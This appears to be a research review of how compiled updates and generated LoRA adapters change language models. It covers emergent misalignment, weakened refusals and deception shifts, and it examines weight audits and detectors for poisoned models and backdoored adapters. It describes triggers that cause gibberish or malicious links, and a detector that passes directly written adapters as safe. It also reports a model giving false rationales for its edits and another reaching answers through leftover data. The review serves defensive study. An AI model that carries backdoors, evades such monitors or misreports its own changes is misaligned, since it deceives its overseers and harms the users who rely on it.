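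In the best of many runs, GSM8K accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2% and MATH-500 accuracy from 7.0% to 32.2%. Another of the best results came from a model that reached 24.2% on MATH-500 with only 16 numbers changed. Those numbers control how quickly the first layer forgets earlier text. In a set of runs that Ling and colleagues had picked beforehand, gains averaged 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

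The model showed little understanding of what it was doing. In its most successful first-stage edit, it multiplied some weights by −1.979, a number it had just read in the statistics. Its explanation was that someone had multiplied these weights by that number by mistake and that the edit removed the scaling, but undoing a multiplication requires division. Its explanation for another accepted edit was "The cost of one chair is $11," copied from a practice problem. When Ling and colleagues listed the layers in order, 62% of the valid edits changed the first layer listed.

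Most of the improvement came from selecting among proposed edits. A program that proposed random edits under the same rules reached 32.8% on GSM8K, compared with 31.9% for self-editing in the same set-up. The model's proposals did help on MATH-500, where self-editing reached 17.3% and the random program found no improvement with an equal budget. Takehi and colleagues had published a simpler edit by GPT-6 Astra to the same model, which sets 256 columns of one attention matrix to zero. When Ling and colleagues tested it on GSM8K, it scored 22.0%, about the same as their best single random edit, at 22.3%. Astra's stronger edit, which reverses the loop direction, scored 66.9%.

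A 0.8-billion-weight model is weak evidence of how well a frontier model explains itself. Astra's explanation also has independent support, because fewer answers hit the token limit and a random direction had little effect. However, Self-WSP shows that a higher score is not evidence for the reason given.

### What "better at mathematics" left open

The request Astra received could describe many different edits. An author model might correct arithmetic errors, change the format of answers or make the model check its work. Astra chose to stop the loops because that raised the practice score most. This choice depended as much on the token limit and sampling settings as on the wording of the request. If the settings had made loops rare, the same request would presumably have led to a different edit, or to almost no improvement, as with Gemma.

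Hennara and colleagues' experiment on visual mathematics shows how this can go wrong. They used the same target model but limited replies to 256 tokens. About 68% of the original model's replies hit this limit, and those replies were rarely right, so Claude Opus 5.5 edited the model to be concise. In the larger run, the edit raised accuracy on held-out practice problems by 4.3 points but lowered it from 24.8% to 17.1% on a private test with harder questions. The edit from the smaller run lowered accuracy on that test to 19.9%. The test had 246 questions, so the smaller drop could be chance, but the larger one probably isn't. An edit made for Arabic handwriting did no harm on the same test, so the damage seems to come from what the mathematics edits were meant to do.

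In both experiments, the practice score mostly rewarded finishing an answer. An edit can help a model finish by stopping it from looping, which removes only useless text, or by shortening its replies, which can remove reasoning that a hard problem needs. Neither the phrase "better at mathematics" nor a rise in the practice score distinguishes between these two edits.

Hennara and colleagues propose that the author model stop after its first tests and state what limits the score and what it intends to change. A person would then approve that diagnosis before any editing begins. The researchers haven't tried this yet, but the MIT edit suggests why it could help. A reviewer who read only "make the model better at mathematics" would have had no reason to expect the score for following instructions to triple. If the reviewer had also read "stop the model repeating itself", they could have predicted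 the increase and asked what would happen to tasks where repetition is correct, such as copying out a list with identical entries.

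## Side effects of compiled updates and of fine-tuning

Astra's edit for mathematics also made the model much better at following instructions. Fine-tuning has side effects too, and some are dangerous. Researchers have measured how fine-tuning changes refusals, deception and general ability across many models and datasets. They have run far fewer such tests on compiled updates, and very few on whether a model with a generated adapter still refuses harmful requests.

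### How a narrow fault spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a quick way to make money. This effect is known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that most of the effect disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. The model had apparently picked up the purpose that the examples implied, which a reviewer who checked only the code would have missed.

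Other groups have since produced the effect with incorrect advice and even with examples that look innocent one by one. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared many such cases under the same conditions. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, using LoRA adapters. They then tested every model for eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. For each kind, they calculated the shift

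Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of answers that misbehave. A rise from 60% to 80% covers half of the remaining distance to 100%, so Δ is 0.5. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets for five of the models. The last two columns are changes in percentage points, and "ability" combines science questions, school mathematics and following instructions.

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Coherent answers | Ability |
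|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 | −6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

For 12 of the datasets, the researchers also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers. These models hardly shifted, so the damage came from the faulty answers rather than the subject matter.

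A good task score is no evidence of safety. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B, the model that SHINE and LatentSkill adapt, became slightly more capable, but it also misbehaved more and a quarter of its answers stopped making sense. Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected on average, but its shift in deception is close to Llama-3.3-70B's. The models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the deception test items before fine-tuning, so Gemma's shift amounts to a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

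A short safety test can miss such changes. Many studies of emergent misalignment use the same eight open-ended questions. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 0.00 on those questions, even though their discriminatory answers had shifted by 0.18. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so small differences between models may be due to chance.

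Qwen3.8-27B's apparent immunity may be due to LoRA reaching the attention matrices in only 16 of the model's 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues suspect that this weakened the adapter's effect. If so, the same restriction might also weaken intended updates.

The harmful tendencies seem to exist in a model before anyone fine-tunes it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations measured before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a few directions in which four unrelated kinds of bad training data all shift the activations. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised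 misalignment to as much as 45.4%.

The second result matters for compiled updates because it involved no training. An adapter that pushes activations in those directions would presumably cause the same misbehaviour, whether the adapter came from gradient descent, a weight generator or an author model.

Broad effects can also be good. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic report that training on reasons for good behaviour, and on documents about the company's constitution for its Claude models, carried over to new situations better than training on cases that resembled the test. Compiling the constitution into an adapter may not bring the same benefit, because a generator like Doc-to-LoRA learns to make a model answer questions about a document, which is different from making it act on the document's principles.

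### Refusals lost to harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the examples contain nothing harmful. In *HyperSafe*, Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary datasets, then gave them the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. The table shows the percentage of requests that led to a harmful answer.

| Fine-tuned on | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
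|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| News classification (AG News) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Science questions (ARC) | 33.8 | 0.2 |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 40.4 | 67.7 |
| General instructions (OpenHermes) | 85.6 | 70.2 |
| Average of 12 datasets | 23.3 | 18.6 |

The same fine-tuning run that raised the LLaMA model's accuracy on PIQA from 44.8% to 88.1% also made it answer 40% of the harmful requests. The damage is hard to predict from the data, since fine-tuning on the science questions ruined one model's refusals but left the other's intact. Experiments in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that harmless examples alone can compromise safety.

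One unconfirmed explanation is that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of an answer. A model that has learned to begin every reply with a short, direct answer may no longer begin with "I can't help with that." This would fit the PIQA result.

Repairing the weights can also cause side effects. Aliev and colleagues tested OneShot, a method that restores refusals by fine-tuning on a single safety example. It cut the LLaMA model's average rate on AdvBench from 23.3% to 0.4%, but average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0%. On the science questions, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 18.8%.

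Their own system, HyperSafe, uses a weight generator but leaves the fine-tuned model alone. It works in three steps:

1. The fine-tuned model processes about 50 prompts from its subject area, and the system averages the activations in each layer.
2. The generator turns these averages into the weights of a small side network, 3% to 4% of the model's size.
3. The side network scores every new prompt for harm. Prompts that score above a threshold get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest as usual.

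HyperSafe reduced harmful answers to below 1% for every test model, including models fine-tuned on datasets that weren't used to train the generator. Average task accuracy fell by less than a point, though the LLaMA model lost 3.5 points on news classification. The side network doesn't alter the answers it lets through, so that loss presumably comes from refusing harmless prompts.

HyperSafe's generator starts from activations instead of a text, so HyperSafe is not a compiled update. HyperSafe also checks only the prompt, so it would let through the innocent questions to which a model with emergent misalignment gives harmful answers.

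### Editing single facts

Research on direct weight edits began with editing facts rather than behaviour. ROME, published in 2022, changes one stored fact with a rank-one update to one layer. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. Both methods run a short optimization to find the output that the edited layer should produce, then calculate the weight change with a formula.

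Early tests of model editing mostly covered the edited fact and its paraphrases. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues tested whether models also made the changes that should follow from an edit, and found that they often did not. For example, a model might name a footballer's new club correctly but still give the old club's league. Similarly, a model with a SHINE adapter could recall a new fact but rarely combine it with its existing knowledge.

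Long series of edits also caused models to forget earlier edits and lose general ability. Some models collapsed after a single ROME edit. In 2024, Gupta and colleagues traced these collapses to an inconsistency in ROME's published code, and their corrected version avoided them. The correction did not solve the problem of related facts.

AlphaEdit (2025) protects existing knowledge with a constraint. Let K be a matrix whose columns are the layer's inputs for facts that should stay the same, and let D be the change that an ordinary edit would make. AlphaEdit chooses a projection P for which PK = 0 and applies DP instead of D:

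(W + DP)K = WK + D(PK) = WK

The layer's output for every protected input therefore stays the same. In practice PK is only close to zero, because the inputs for a large body of knowledge use most directions at least slightly. The constraint also protects only the inputs the developer included in K, so a refusal that depends on other inputs could still change.

### Loading a generated adapter and asking about something else

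Doc-to-LoRA reports the most direct test of a generated adapter on unrelated questions. Charakorn and colleagues took questions from SQuAD and replaced the passage that answers them with either the sentence "You are a useful assistant" or a book chapter of about 4,000 tokens. The models therefore had to know the answers already. The unmodified model received the replacement text in its prompt, while the other models had it in their weights. Scores measure word overlap with the right answer.

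| Model | Assistant sentence | Book chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, text in the prompt | 0.201 | 0.175 |
| Ordinary context distillation | 0.211 | 0.203 |
| Doc-to-LoRA adapter | 0.096 | 0.126 |

The generated adapter cut the score by about half with the assistant sentence and by 28% with the book chapter, while distillation caused no loss. The assistant sentence contains no facts that could interfere with the model's knowledge, so most of the damage must come from the generator. Charakorn and colleagues suspect this happens because every question in the generator's training data was about the document it came with. They suggest adding unrelated questions to that data, and mention constrained edits such as AlphaEdit as another possible remedy.

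Putting a text into weights does not always cause this much damage. In *Locas* (2026), a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model memorized a whole book by training at the time of use. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 60.4% to 59.8% with one method and to 60.2% with another. The comparison is loose because MMLU is multiple-choice, unlike the SQuAD questions, but it supports the same conclusion as the distillation result.

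vSFT's household adapter also damaged unrelated abilities, as its scores on long texts showed. Neither experiment covers refusals or honesty. SHINE's main experiments measure recall, question answering and summarizing. No published study appears to have taken a general-purpose generator such as Text-to-LoRA, SHINE or LatentSkill, loaded its adapters and measured whether the model still refused harmful requests or told the truth. The same seems to be true of edits by author models, which researchers have tested on unrelated tasks and ordinary text.

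This gap matters because developers may want to compile safety instructions. Charakorn and colleagues call safety and alignment prompts "prime candidates for internalization", since they otherwise have to stay in the prompt all the time. No published evidence shows that such instructions still work after the current generator compiles them.

### Adapters compiled from safety policies

One specialized generator has been tested on refusals. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) turns written safety policies into adapters for two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The eight policies cover subjects such as violence, privacy and misinformation. A frozen embedding model converts each policy into a vector, an attention network combines the vectors, and a small generator outputs a LoRA adapter that every layer shares. An operator can switch a policy off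 by masking its vector.

With all policies on, the 7-billion-weight model gave safe answers to 97.6% of harmful test requests. The unmodified model scored 80.0%, the same model with the policies in its prompt 93.6%, and a fine-tuned model 97.0%. A generated adapter can therefore strengthen refusals about as well as fine-tuning when its generator has been trained for that purpose. The published results don't show how many harmless requests the adapted model refused, and refusing too many requests is an obvious way to raise a safety score.

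Pathmanathan and Huang also tested for side effects by switching off two policies at a time and counting how often the model's reasoning mentioned each of three policies. Mentions of the two switched-off policies should fall, and mentions of the third should stay the same. The table averages their results over both models and all three pairs of policies.

| Method | Fall in the two policies switched off | Change in the third, up or down |
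|---|---|---|
| Generated adapters | 54% | 15% |
| Policies in the prompt | 43% | 21% |
| Separately fine-tuned models | 32% | 33% |

The generated adapters made more of the intended change and less of the unintended one than fine-tuning did. This is the best evidence so far that compiled updates can have smaller side effects than fine-tuning. Part of the advantage probably comes from using one generator for every combination. Its adapters differ only because their inputs do, without the chance differences that separate fine-tuning runs introduce.

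Side effects still occurred, and their direction was unpredictable. Switching off the privacy and sexual-content policies raised mentions of misinformation by 35% in the larger model and lowered them by 20% in the smaller one. These mentions were counted in the model's reasoning, which can change without changing the answer. With the sexual-content policy off, the model reasoned less about that policy but still answered safely, because its original training had already taught it to.

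The result does not extend to new instructions. The tests used the same eight policies as the generator's training, in new combinations. Nobody tested a ninth policy or a reworded one, so in these experiments the source text works more like a way to select among known policies than a specification that a user could write.

### Whether small updates do less damage

Compiled updates might have fewer side effects because the set of possible updates is small. Program-as-Weights, for example, can only mix a fixed set of matrices. Research on LoRA, which also restricts updates, offers some support. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) cites several studies in which LoRA preserved earlier abilities well, even after substantial training. However, *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) cites other work that found forgetting with LoRA too.

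The argument is much weaker for safety. Domingues and colleagues note that a single rank-one adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment, and Aliev and colleagues' models lost their refusals through rank-16 LoRA adapters. In a smaller comparison on four datasets, models gave harmful answers to 21.8% of requests after LoRA and 14.6% after full fine-tuning. This comparison gives no sign that a smaller update is safer, though it is shaky because its LoRA figure for the science questions is far below those in the paper's main results.

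The persona experiment suggests why. Removing the harmful directions from the gradient, which restricts how the weights can move, left misalignment at 26.6%. Removing them from the activations was the only method that worked. Restricting the weights helps if it keeps the activations out of the harmful directions, but limiting how many weights can change does not guarantee that.

Combining adapters can also undo the benefit of keeping each one small. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, merged four publicly available LoRA adapters into Llama-3.1-8B. A simple merge lowered the model's score by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test. At half strength, the merged adapters caused no clear loss. The researchers had first excluded adapters made for a different version of the base model and adapters that changed almost nothing. Including these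 would have exaggerated the measured interference by about ten points.

A better reason for optimism is that a user who writes a description supplies no examples. Fine-tuning on insecure code went wrong because of something in the examples, and a short description leaves less room for a hidden fault. But the generator's own training examples also shape the update, and a few bad ones might matter even among hundreds of tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects increased broad misalignment. That experiment fine-tuned a model directly, and nobody appears to have repeated it with a generator.

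### One generator behind every update

A fault in a generator can affect every adapter it produces, as the assistant sentence suggests for Doc-to-LoRA, whereas a fault in a fine-tuned adapter affects only that adapter. HyperSafe's generator is another example. When Aliev and colleagues left datasets of general instructions out of its training, harmful answers rose substantially for all the test models they tried, including those fine-tuned for other purposes.

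Some generators build the common part in deliberately. Devine, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizer*, generate adapters from documents for DeepSeek v4 Flash, a model with 284 billion weights. Their system splits a document into k pieces, makes a rank-16 block for each piece and adds one more block that is the same for every document:

ΔW = α (B₁A₁ + … + BₖAₖ + B_common A_common)

Here α is a fixed scale. Devine and colleagues say the common block supplies a general correction that every adapter should carry. If this block weakened refusals, every adapter compiled for the model would weaken them too, however harmless the source document.

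The same design makes the fault easier to find, because a developer could load the common block alone and test it, whereas with SHINE they would have to estimate it first. If training on unrelated questions repairs Doc-to-LoRA's generator, every later adapter would benefit, but adapters already in use would have to be compiled again.

For generators without a separate common block, the assistant sentence suggests a simple procedure. A developer could compile a neutral sentence and compare the resulting model with the original on refusals, honesty and general ability. Any difference would come mostly from the generator. The developer could then compare an adapter made from a user's text with the neutral one to see what the text added. The first comparison can be thorough because it is needed only once for each version of the generator and target model, but the second has to be repeated for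 every new text.

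## Finding out what an update does by reading the weights

Testing an adapter for side effects by running the adapted model covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try. However many tests are run, they can miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Auditing the weights avoids this problem in principle, because everything an update does depends on its weights. In practice, audits have worked very well on networks that an author model designed, but much less well on trained networks.

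### Turning a written network back into code

Astra's Breakout network is the most favourable case. Goworek and colleagues gave its weights to two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra itself, in separate sessions and asked each to translate the network into Python. Both models had the game's rules and source code. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network, or any layer of it, on an input. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and both matched its average score of 502.9 over 1,000 games.

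The network is easy to translate because its few nonzero weights are large enough to make its units act as switches. Suppose a unit computes

200 × (landing column − paddle column) − 100

and outputs zero whenever the result is negative. Columns are whole numbers, so the result is at least 100 if the ball will land to the right of the paddle and at most −100 otherwise. The unit is therefore an if-statement, and a reader can write it down as one. In a network trained with PPO, no single unit corresponds to a condition like this.

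The two models also decompiled the network without any information about the game. Both worked out that the inputs form a 10 × 10 grid, and Opus 5.5 identified the ball, its trail and the paddle. Decompiling also worked on two weak Breakout networks, which scored 14 and 1. The recovered programs matched these networks in every tested state, including their mistakes. This matters for auditing because a reviewer needs to know what a network does rather than what its author meant it to do. A model doesn't have to be good at writing weights to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the network that scored 14, decompiled Astra's network without an error.

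Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, found the same divide across 210 tasks that involve building, changing or analysing small networks. Astra could write code and run a network up to 50 times. It solved all 478 problems whose weights a program had constructed, while 241 of its 243 failures involved trained weights. In one kind of problem, a network of about 20 units contained six counters, and Astra had to say how many steps each output takes to repeat. For example, counters of length 7, 11 and 13 return to their starting point together only after 7 × 11 × 13 = 1,001 steps. Some of the answers exceeded ten trillion steps, but each run could cover only 1,024. Astra read the length of each counter from the weights, calculated the answers and got all 20 problems right without running a network.

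An edit to a language model falls between the two cases. Astra's edit for mathematics is simple in form, since it pushes 128 columns of weights along a single direction. But the meaning of that direction depends on the trained network around it, which nobody designed.

### What the input layer shows

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra the 17,253 weights of a network trained on Breakout, again without tools, and it named the game with 99% confidence. According to Honnibal, Astra identified all four game networks in the experiment and the shapes that three small image generators draw. Maier cautions that some of the post's results rest on three or four correct answers to toy problems, but the replication supports the results described here. Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the game in 12 of 12 tests. Both fell to chance when Goworek and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each matrix, so the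 answers came from the weights.

The clues came mostly from the network's first layer. The network has 500 inputs, two layers of 32 units and five outputs, so the first layer contains 500 × 32 + 32 = 16,032 weights, or 93% of the total. Each input stands for one kind of object in one cell of the board, and the prompt labelled the kinds, such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke showed that three lines of Python can turn this layer into a heatmap by measuring the overall size of the 32 weights leaving each input. Breakout's paddle then appears as a bar along the bottom row, and Pac-Man's maze is clearly visible.

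As in the trained calendar network, inputs that are always zero in training keep their small starting weights. The heatmap therefore mostly shows where each kind of object appeared during training, which is useful but doesn't show how the network responds to them.

To separate the two, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment and questioned Astra three times about each:

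- In Whac-A-Mole, the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but thought that the player collects a mole by stepping on it.
- In a reversed Space Invaders, the player is an asteroid falling toward a ship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a descent through moving hazards to a target on the bottom row. It never noticed that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger.
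- In a shooting game, the player stays on the middle row, and "up" and "down" fire shots. Astra worked this out in one run, reasoning that actions with strong weights must do something even if the player never leaves the row. In the other two runs it took the targets for things to catch.

Astra reliably recovered the layout but rarely the mechanics. Goworek and colleagues point out that an audit would need to catch this kind of behaviour, such as which action hits a mole.

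### Correct arithmetic and wrong conclusions

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) attributes an LLM's reading of network weights to accurate local calculation and prior expectations. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers (about 125,000 each), but no tools, dataset names or class names.

For one network, Opus 5.5 inferred that training had stopped after about three steps. The network stored a running estimate of how much its activations vary. The estimate starts at 1, and each training step replaces it with 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the new measurement. If the new measurements are close to zero, the estimate is about 0.9³ = 0.729 after three steps, and the stored values were near that number.

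The conclusions about meaning were much less reliable. Ahmed's clearest test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Opus 5.5 recognized a CIFAR-10 network and identified that its outputs fall into two groups. Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which leaves the network's accuracy unchanged, and asked again. Opus 5.5 found the vehicle group at its new position but named the classes in their usual order. It described the outputs for automobile, ship and truck as four-legged animals, and it was wrong about all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted.

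When the data was unfamiliar, Opus 5.5 guessed a familiar dataset instead. One network classified satellite images of land with 99.57% accuracy. Opus 5.5 was 70% confident that it classified animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Opus 5.5 had found a real feature in the weights that responds to green, and Ahmed's check confirmed that the feature favours the output for trees, but Opus 5.5 had misinterpreted it.

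These results come mostly from single runs on one model, and following 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible for any reader. Still, errors of this kind are especially harmful in an audit, because an audit is meant to find behaviour nobody expected. Auditors also can't rely on the model's stated confidence to reveal these errors. Goworek and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro eight game networks with shuffled weights, and it answered "Pac-Man" for seven of them at a median confidence of 80%.

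Tools remove the need for mental arithmetic, but Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani found that Astra could still go wrong on trained networks. In one task, it had to match the shuffled outputs of a pet classifier to 12 breeds. On the versions that supplied three names or none, it succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts. Astra had succeeded in four of five attempts on an early build of the task, because some starting weights had survived training. It could use them to reconstruct the random-number generator that had produced them, and then use the generator to recover the hidden answer. After the researchers rebuilt the files, it failed all five times. A correct answer in an audit can therefore come from data left in the file by accident rather than from understanding the network.

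This ability is improving quickly. On 30 problems that the researchers chose because Astra had done badly on them, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra solved 29 and Astra solved 13. Half of the problems depended on photographs neither model could see, and of those 15, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 14 and Astra solved 1. Choosing the problems this way exaggerates the gap, but a model with code and a few test runs can clearly now do better than Astra did.

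### Audits of poisoned models and malicious adapters

The MIT post proposes auditing language models without running them, but its own evidence was discouraging. According to Ahmed, Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), but it could once it had access to their attention patterns.

Goworek and colleagues ran a larger set of audits. Astra could open the weights as text files but could not execute any code. It was always given two candidates and knew that one was bad. The first two audits used language models with 190 million weights. The poisoned model writes gibberish when its input contains the keyword `<SUDO>`. The poisoned examples appeared throughout training in one audit and in extra training at the end in the other.

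The other audits used adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Two gave the model harmless personas, one that explains things as if to a child and one that is gloomy and reluctant to help. Two gave it malicious personas, a constant liar and a scammer. In the hardest audit, one adapter was harmless and the other had a backdoor that made the model insert malicious links or refuse all requests.

With two candidates, random guessing is right half the time. The last column gives the probability that it would do at least as well as Astra.

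| Which of the two is bad? | Astra | Average from guessing | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Model poisoned afterwards | 7 of 10 | 5 | 17% |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | 23 of 32 | 16 | 1% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 16 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high effort | 17 of 32 | 16 | 43% |

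Luck can't plausibly explain the first result, but Astra's reasoning was partly wrong. It noticed that a few reserved tokens, which hardly ever occur in ordinary text, had trained weights in one model and untrained weights in the other, and it took these tokens for the trigger. They more likely appeared in the gibberish, which draws on the whole vocabulary. An attack that made the model write ordinary words would presumably not change these tokens' weights. The two models also came from separate training runs, so they differed far more than a model and its fine-tuned copy do.

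The second audit is closer to checking an update, because the poisoned model is the clean one plus a small change. Guessing by coin flip would get at least seven out of ten right about one time in six. Astra mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that the model had learned to stop early.

Astra appears to do better than guessing on malicious personas, but the 32 tests reuse the same four adapters, so they are not independent. Suppose Astra judged the adapters by an irrelevant property, such as which layers have the largest weights. That property would rank both malicious adapters above both harmless ones in one case out of six by chance, and Astra would then look like a good auditor in every test. Its explanations did focus on the size of particular layers. Astra failed completely on backdoored adapters.

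Astra never identified a trigger or described what a bad model or adapter does. There are so many possible keywords that guessing would almost never succeed, so a score of zero is no worse than chance. But this failure makes the successes less useful. An auditor usually has one file rather than two and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. Suspicion alone doesn't tell the auditor what to test.

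Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights, also identified the model that was poisoned throughout training, in 23 of the 28 runs it finished. It performed at chance on the model poisoned after training (8 of 21) and on the malicious personas (14 of 32).

### Statistical detectors for LoRA adapters

Another kind of audit looks for statistical traces in an update without interpreting its meaning. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that a backdoor is a simple rule, such as writing "HACKED" whenever the token "cf" appears, and that a simple rule concentrates an update in few directions.

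Any update BA of rank r is a sum of r rank-one pieces with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, called singular values. Dividing each by their total gives shares πⱼ that add up to 1. Two of the detector's measurements are

E = π₁

H = −Σⱼ πⱼ log πⱼ

E is the strongest piece's share of the total strength, and H, the entropy, is high when the strengths are even. Strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give E = 0.8 and H = 0.64, while 4, 3 and 3 give E = 0.4 and H = 1.09. The other three measurements are σ₁, the strength of the strongest piece; the overall size of the update; and a number that rises when a few entries are unusually large. The detector computes all five for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, which makes 20 numbers per adapter. A simple classifier learns to weight them from 400 harmless and 100 poisoned examples.

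The detector made no mistakes on new adapters for three language models, with 50 harmless and 50 poisoned adapters for each model. It did far better than Astra's reading and requires no knowledge of the trigger. However, the new adapters used the same two kinds of trigger as the examples, so the test doesn't cover unfamiliar attacks. The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector and doesn't try to spread the backdoor over more directions. Screening a large public collection requires a very low rate of false alarms, and zero false alarms in 150 harmless adapters is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. If one adapter in a thousand were poisoned, a 2% rate would mean about 20 false alarms for every real backdoor.

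Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, asked whether similar measurements can identify what an adapter was trained to do. He trained 38 adapters for a 3-billion-weight Llama model, some of them on pairs of answers with the good and bad answers swapped, so that the model came to prefer harmful or unhelpful answers. He scored his detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen adapter of one kind above a randomly chosen adapter of another. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect sorting. The detectors scored 1.00 on every pair of categories, although each category had only two to five adapters in the test.

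More important here, a detector in the same study failed on adapters made without gradient descent. Paul built ten of these by measuring how the model's activations differ between two contrasting sets of texts and writing the resulting direction straight into the LoRA matrices, much as Astra wrote its edit against looping. The detector, trained on the fine-tuned adapters, scored all ten as less dangerous than every harmful fine-tuned adapter, an AUC of 0.00. Paul concludes that such a monitor would pass them as safe.

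Paul acknowledges a serious weakness in the result. The directly written adapters broke the model, which produced only incoherent text, so their odd geometry may come from a faulty method rather than from the absence of training. But when the detector's examples included some of these adapters, it separated them perfectly from harmless ones. The measurements were therefore informative, and the detector had learned only what one method's adapters look like.

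### Models that describe their own changes

A detector can flag an adapter but not explain it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an interpreter that answers in words. It is itself a LoRA adapter, and attaching it to a changed model makes the model describe the change. Given many weight changes Δᵢ with known descriptions yᵢ, training minimizes

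L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P( yᵢ | q ; θ + Δᵢ + A )

where θ stands for the original weights, A for the interpreter and q for a fixed question such as "What topic were you trained on?" Strictly speaking, this is not a weight audit, because the model has to run to answer the question. But the auditor needs neither the trigger nor any test inputs.

For one experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 small adapters. Each makes the model refer to a particular topic, such as basketball, but only after a secret three-digit code. They kept back 100 of them for testing. In another experiment, each adapter had learned about a news event from 100 stories, and the interpreter had to supply the headline. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. These are the averages for Qwen3-4B:

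| Interpreter | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on news headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None (changed model answers directly) | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Asking the changed model 20 ordinary questions hardly revealed the hidden topics either, with a score of 1.38, so the interpreter finds something that ordinary testing misses. It also worked on a kind of trigger absent from its training, an invisible character in the text. But an interpreter for one kind of change is useless for the other, so an auditor who doesn't know which kind to expect could get a fluent but wrong answer. Goel and colleagues expect more varied training data to help.

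The interpreter failed at triggers, as Astra did. Goel and colleagues trained a version to report the secret code, and it got none right in 100 tests on each of five models. With a thousand possible codes, guessing would produce an average of 0.5 correct answers in 500 tests, so the interpreter did no better than chance.

Goel and colleagues suggest that triggers may be harder to report in principle. A model can reveal a topic just by producing a version of the hidden behaviour, but to reveal a trigger it has to work backward from the mechanism that recognizes it. They compare this to a program that scrambles its input irreversibly and answers "yes" if the result equals a stored value. Anyone who reads the program can see that some input produces a "yes", but not which one. They describe this explanation as partly speculative.

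General-purpose models can attempt the same job with code. In one *WeightBench* task, they use the difference in weights to work out what concept a round of fine-tuning taught, without running the model. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744 on all ten reading tasks combined, but the published scores don't show how either did on this one.

### Whether these tools work on generated adapters

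Puertolas Merenciano, Paul, Goel and their colleagues report no tests on adapters from a weight generator. The closest study is by Swadha and colleagues, who matched LatentSkill's adapters to known skill files. This is easier than detecting or describing something unknown.

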